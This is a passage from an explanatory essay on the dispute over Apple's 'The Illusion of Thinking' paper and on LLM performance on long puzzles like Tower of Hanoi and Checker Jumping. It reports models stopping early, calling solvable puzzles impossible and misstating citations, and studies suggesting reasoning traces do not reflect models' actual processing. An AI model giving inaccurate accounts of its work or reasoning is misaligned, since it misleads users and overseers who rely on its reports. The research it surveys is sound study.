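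In a single response, GPT-5 could complete 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These lengths don't carry over directly to the Tower of Hanoi, because numbers can be added in any order, whereas each move of a disk depends on the position before it. But they do show that the point of failure depends heavily on the model. The p^n formula helps explain why. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model can complete half the time from about 69 to 693.

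Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models complete arithmetic procedures to follow at temperature zero. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Some models answered too early or wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained, so giving up and errors occur together. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) found a similar decline when models had to follow the rules of simple state machines. Larger models did better over short runs but remained unstable over long ones.

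Stopping early was also the more common failure in an experiment from Pai and Xian's *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026). They had the open model gpt-oss-120b direct the calculation of a cryptographic hash, which takes 196 dependent steps. With one provider, 71 runs looped, stopped or were aborted before producing an answer. Another 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those were exactly right.

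In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small standard model. For each move, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked it for the next move and the resulting position. Their system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

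Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often models got a single move wrong. The rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. o3-mini had the lowest rate among the commercial models they compared, yet it was one of the models that collapsed in Apple's test. The individual moves of a large puzzle are therefore no harder than those of a small one, and the difficulty is producing them as one long sequence. The full run does not show that a model can do this alone, because the surrounding program kept track of the position and corrected errors. It also does not test planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy. That may be why it succeeded where Gemini, working a few moves at a time without a supplied strategy, had failed at eight disks.

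Splitting the work into single moves was much less effective for Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini rarely made errors on any move in the Tower of Hanoi, but in Checker Jumping its errors were concentrated on a few moves that it got wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot correct those errors because most of the votes are wrong. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13. When the researchers also had it predict several moves ahead and combined the overlapping predictions, it solved 76% with 13.

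In most of the Checker Jumping errors, the model chose a correct move but then copied the new board wrongly, typically leaving one checker out of a long row of identical letters. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, the model more often chose the wrong move.

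## Whether the results show a lack of generalizable problem-solving

A model that omits a checker while copying a long row may still have a correct method for solving the puzzle. Whether that method is "generalizable" depends on the definition, and people in this dispute have used at least three.

In the narrowest sense, problem-solving is generalizable if a method that works on a four-disk Tower of Hanoi also works on ten disks. A broader sense is the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles without a remembered method. The broadest is competence across real problems, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A calculator can add any numbers that fit its display but cannot do a crossword, and many good engineers would lose their place in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

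### The argument in premises

The strong reading of the Apple paper, which Hassid's post made popular, needs three premises:

1. Reasoning models fail on large versions of the puzzles.
2. They fail because their reasoning breaks down.
3. The puzzles stand for problem-solving in general.

If all three are true, the models lack a general ability to solve problems.

The failures on large puzzles are well established for the models Apple tested, but they are direct evidence only about the effect of puzzle size. Whether poor reasoning explains them depends on the puzzle. Errors in carrying out the steps could explain much of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, whereas the early mistakes in River Crossing look more like bad planning and may also be evidence that problem-solving skills don't transfer. Applying these results to real problems requires assuming that the puzzles are representative.

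### Do four puzzles stand for everything else?

Shojaee and colleagues concede in the paper's limitations section that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", which counts against that assumption. They add that a simulator can check every move of a puzzle, but that such checking may not be feasible in less structured fields, and that this limits how far their analysis generalizes.

The revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" explains that it mostly tracks each model's performance within a puzzle and avoids comparisons between puzzles, because the models did so much worse on River Crossing than on far longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If performance on one puzzle predicts performance on another so poorly, performance on four puzzles is unlikely to predict how well a model does in medicine or software.

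In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus asked why anyone should expect a model to get military strategy or molecular biology right if it can't reliably execute something as basic as the Tower of Hanoi. This would be a good argument if difficulty were a single scale. But the Tower of Hanoi requires no insight once the solver knows the rule, and Apple's marking gave no credit after one slip, whereas a molecular biologist needs a great deal of insight and can go back and correct slips.

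Marcus's better argument is that other studies found similar failures. He cited work from Tal Linzen's group at New York University, in which models handled small grammars and short strings but lost accuracy quickly as these grew. In another post, he cited the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, where models scored zero on hard problems that they could not have seen in training. Failures on several kinds of task support a general claim much better than failures on four puzzles do. But they show only that the models of mid-2025 were unreliable on hard tasks, which is a weaker conclusion than that they lacked a general problem-solving ability.

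Lawrence Chan, who had reproduced part of the Apple study, distrusts this type of argument. Researchers have been announcing fundamental limits of neural networks for about 60 years, and he sees a common pattern in their arguments. They concede that the networks do impressive things, show that the networks fail in a simplified setting, and conclude that the impressive things are an illusion. In the late 1960s, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network cannot represent "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. But networks with more layers can represent it.

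That record is a reason for caution, but not proof that this argument fails. Chan objects more specifically that critics treat reasoning as all or nothing, so they assume a model that doesn't run the general algorithm must be reciting from memory. He argues that most human reasoning is somewhere in between. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and mathematicians rely heavily on intuition. He would rather ask how far a model's learned shortcuts extend to the problems people care about.

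Chan also described what would persuade him of a limit: a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, an explanation of how it fits with what models can already do, and a reason to expect the limit to survive further research. The Apple paper shows clear trends within each puzzle but gives little reason to think better models would follow them.

### People fail at long puzzles too

Chan wrote that he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error, and would write a program instead. He said that, by the paper's logic, he too lacks generalizable reasoning. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan of Pfizer objected that Apple had no human results for comparison. They suggested that a person facing thousands of moves would sensibly stop trying, and that the models' falling effort may be similar.

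Iman Mirzadeh told Marcus that the authors were not claiming that people have no limits. The authors based their conclusion that the models' process is illogical on what they observed in the models' "thoughts". This argument depends on how well reasoning traces reflect what a model does, which researchers still dispute.

Marcus concedes that many people fail with eight disks, but he argues that machines should do better, since people invented computers to carry out long, tedious calculations reliably. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. He adds that people often fail because they lack memory, which can't justify the same failure in a language model because it has gigabytes of memory.

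This is a reasonable standard for a machine that people will depend on, but it doesn't make the inference valid. If a person can have a general ability to solve problems and still fail with eight disks, the same failure can't show that a model lacks that ability. The point about memory is also weaker than it looks, because most of those gigabytes hold what the model learned in training, and the model still has to keep track of the disks through the text it writes.

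Others think AGI is the wrong test. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), said he was interested only in whether language models have useful applications today. The puzzles provide very little evidence about that.

### Distribution shift

The argument Marcus considers most important is that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it, a problem known as distribution shift. He has made this argument since 1998, and it does not depend on any comparison with people. In an experiment he published in 1999, seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. He regards Apple's puzzles as another demonstration of the same weakness.

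Puzzle size is an imperfect measure of distance from the training data, however. Outsiders don't know exactly what that data contains, and a larger puzzle usually has a longer solution. A model could fail with ten disks because the case is unfamiliar or because the list of moves is long. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, writing that the models' handling of complexity follows the solution patterns learned in training more closely than the problem's actual complexity.

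Chan's finding that models did better on River Crossing under its traditional names is better evidence, because the rules and solution length stayed the same. It supports a claim about transfer, that 2025 models did worse on a puzzle when its wording was unfamiliar. Chan mentioned it only in a footnote, without scores.

Whatever the cause, Marcus draws a sound practical conclusion that users can't assume a model that solves small cases will handle larger ones. Models that succeed with six disks give "the illusion of mastery" and then collapse by eight.

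### Programs instead of move lists

Some critics proposed letting the models write programs. Lawsen asked for a Lua function that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. He reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but said in a footnote that he had run too few trials for firm statistics. He said he tested "the same models", but only one of the four he listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study. The others were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

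A model that writes a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi has a method that generalizes to any number of disks, even if it can't carry out the steps itself. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is poor evidence that the model could find a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

Khan and colleagues used River Crossing, which requires more searching. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and in some runs it labeled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With the ability to run Python code, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, a standard model, solved that puzzle. They typically used breadth-first search, which tries every position reachable in one crossing, then every position reachable in two, and so on.

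The researchers then gave both models 20 pairs and a four-person boat. GPT-4o followed a plausible but wrong rule and produced an invalid solution. o4-mini also began with a wrong rule, but it ran a simulation, found the mistake and switched to moving the pairs together, which works. Khan and colleagues present this as success far beyond the original collapse, which is too generous because the fourth seat makes the puzzle much easier and the evidence comes from a few saved chat sessions. The difference between the two models is more interesting, because access to tools doesn't explain it. Both could run code, but only o4-mini found its mistake and looked for another method.

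Shojaee and colleagues replied in the revised paper that they wanted to assess how models reason, and that letting them use tools would test something else. They compared the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Marcus had used the same analogy in June 2025. He also called the success with code a "huge win" for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

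The analogy is a fair answer to Lawsen's test, since a model can write a textbook program from memory, but it is a weaker defence of the long move lists. Students can show in a few lines that they understand integration. A teacher who set a problem with 1,023 near-identical steps, and gave no marks after a single slip, would mostly be testing how careful the students are.

The authors also cite philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They use it to argue that a model can use tools successfully without understanding the problem. But the same argument applies to a model that writes out every move itself, and if it is right, no puzzle score could demonstrate understanding.

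Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools are valuable when the algorithm is unknown and the model has to develop it. Newly invented puzzles, with code allowed, would therefore test transfer more directly than asking for a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves or a textbook program.

### What the authors changed

The November 2025 revision makes somewhat narrower claims. It changes accuracy "collapsing to zero" to "near-zero" and removes "crucial" and "true" from the phrase "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities" at the end of the abstract. Removing "true" matters more, because the word implied that the models might only be imitating reasoning.

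The claim about generalization also changed, from models that "reason inconsistently across puzzles" in the first abstract to models that do so "across scales" in the revised one. The revised claim is about different sizes of a problem instead of different problems, and is much closer to what the experiments measured.

"The Illusion of Thinking" kept the word "fundamental" when it was revised, though. The first version's conclusion refers to "fundamental limitations in current models". The revised version's replies to critics describe the models' failure to benefit from a supplied algorithm as a sign of "a more fundamental failure mode". The paper is more careful about River Crossing, where it suggests only that models "may have limited capability" for checking constraints while planning.

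NeurIPS accepted *The Illusion of Thinking* for its 2025 conference, and the version in the proceedings has the softened ending. Apple's page for the paper still has the original abstract, including "across puzzles", so readers who start there see the broader claim.

### Newer models on the puzzles

In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping. They tested the model at low reasoning effort, using the same methods as for o4-mini: first voting on single moves, then lookahead, in which the model also predicts several moves ahead.

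| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Solved, voting on single moves | Solved, with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 failed completely on single moves with 15 checkers but recovered with 16. If its method had stopped working beyond some size, its scores would have stayed low. Its errors were concentrated on a few boards, where it typically added an extra blue checker to a long row. Other models had trouble with largely different boards, which suggests that the boards themselves are not especially hard.

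With lookahead, GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million tokens per solution at 17 checkers, for a puzzle that an ordinary program can solve almost instantly. Marcus's complaint about reliability therefore still applied to a much newer model, although its failures seemed more scattered than beginning at a particular level of difficulty.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. But if a training quirk caused the failures, Apple measured a real failure and was mistaken only about how long it would last. Bubeck gave no puzzle scores for the newer models, but his claim about them is plausible because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro had already stayed stable on River Crossing in tests by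 Utsho and colleagues.

Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed an "inference horizon", the limit of a model's training and its ability to follow steps. Newer models appear to have pushed this limit further, though unevenly. He thinks they mostly do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, and usually haven't learned the underlying algorithm.

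Researchers have found other reasons to doubt reasoning traces. When Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in openly available models had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that reasoning models are more accurate but says the text they write doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside them.

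These findings weaken Mirzadeh's inference that disorderly traces reflect an illogical process. They equally weaken Bubeck's claim that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", which he supported by pointing to its published chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

### New mathematics and everyday research

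"The Illusion of Thinking" goes furthest when it suggests that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers. The strongest evidence against this is new mathematics, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. In May 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

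Reasoning models have also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The rediscoveries are weaker evidence than the improvements, because those solutions already existed.

In June 2025, Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". That description no longer fits, because a model has solved the unit distance problem, which experts had failed to solve. But none of these results shows that models can now execute long move lists reliably. The results also come from mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and Kambhampati thinks this gives developers a convenient signal for training.

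Where there is no such clear test, how a model reached its answer matters more. Mitchell's research found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. She told Quanta Magazine that people can trust these systems only if they get the right answer for the right reason. Although Chan had doubts about the Apple paper, he wrote in June 2025 that he had to check the research o3 and Claude Opus 4 did for him because they sometimes misstated the contents of a citation. He thought such problems were getting better.

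A model that misstates citations is less competent at real problems, but this failure has little to do with losing track of disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's puzzles couldn't have revealed it, because each puzzle comes with a fixed goal and a complete set of rules, and the solver never has to consult a source.
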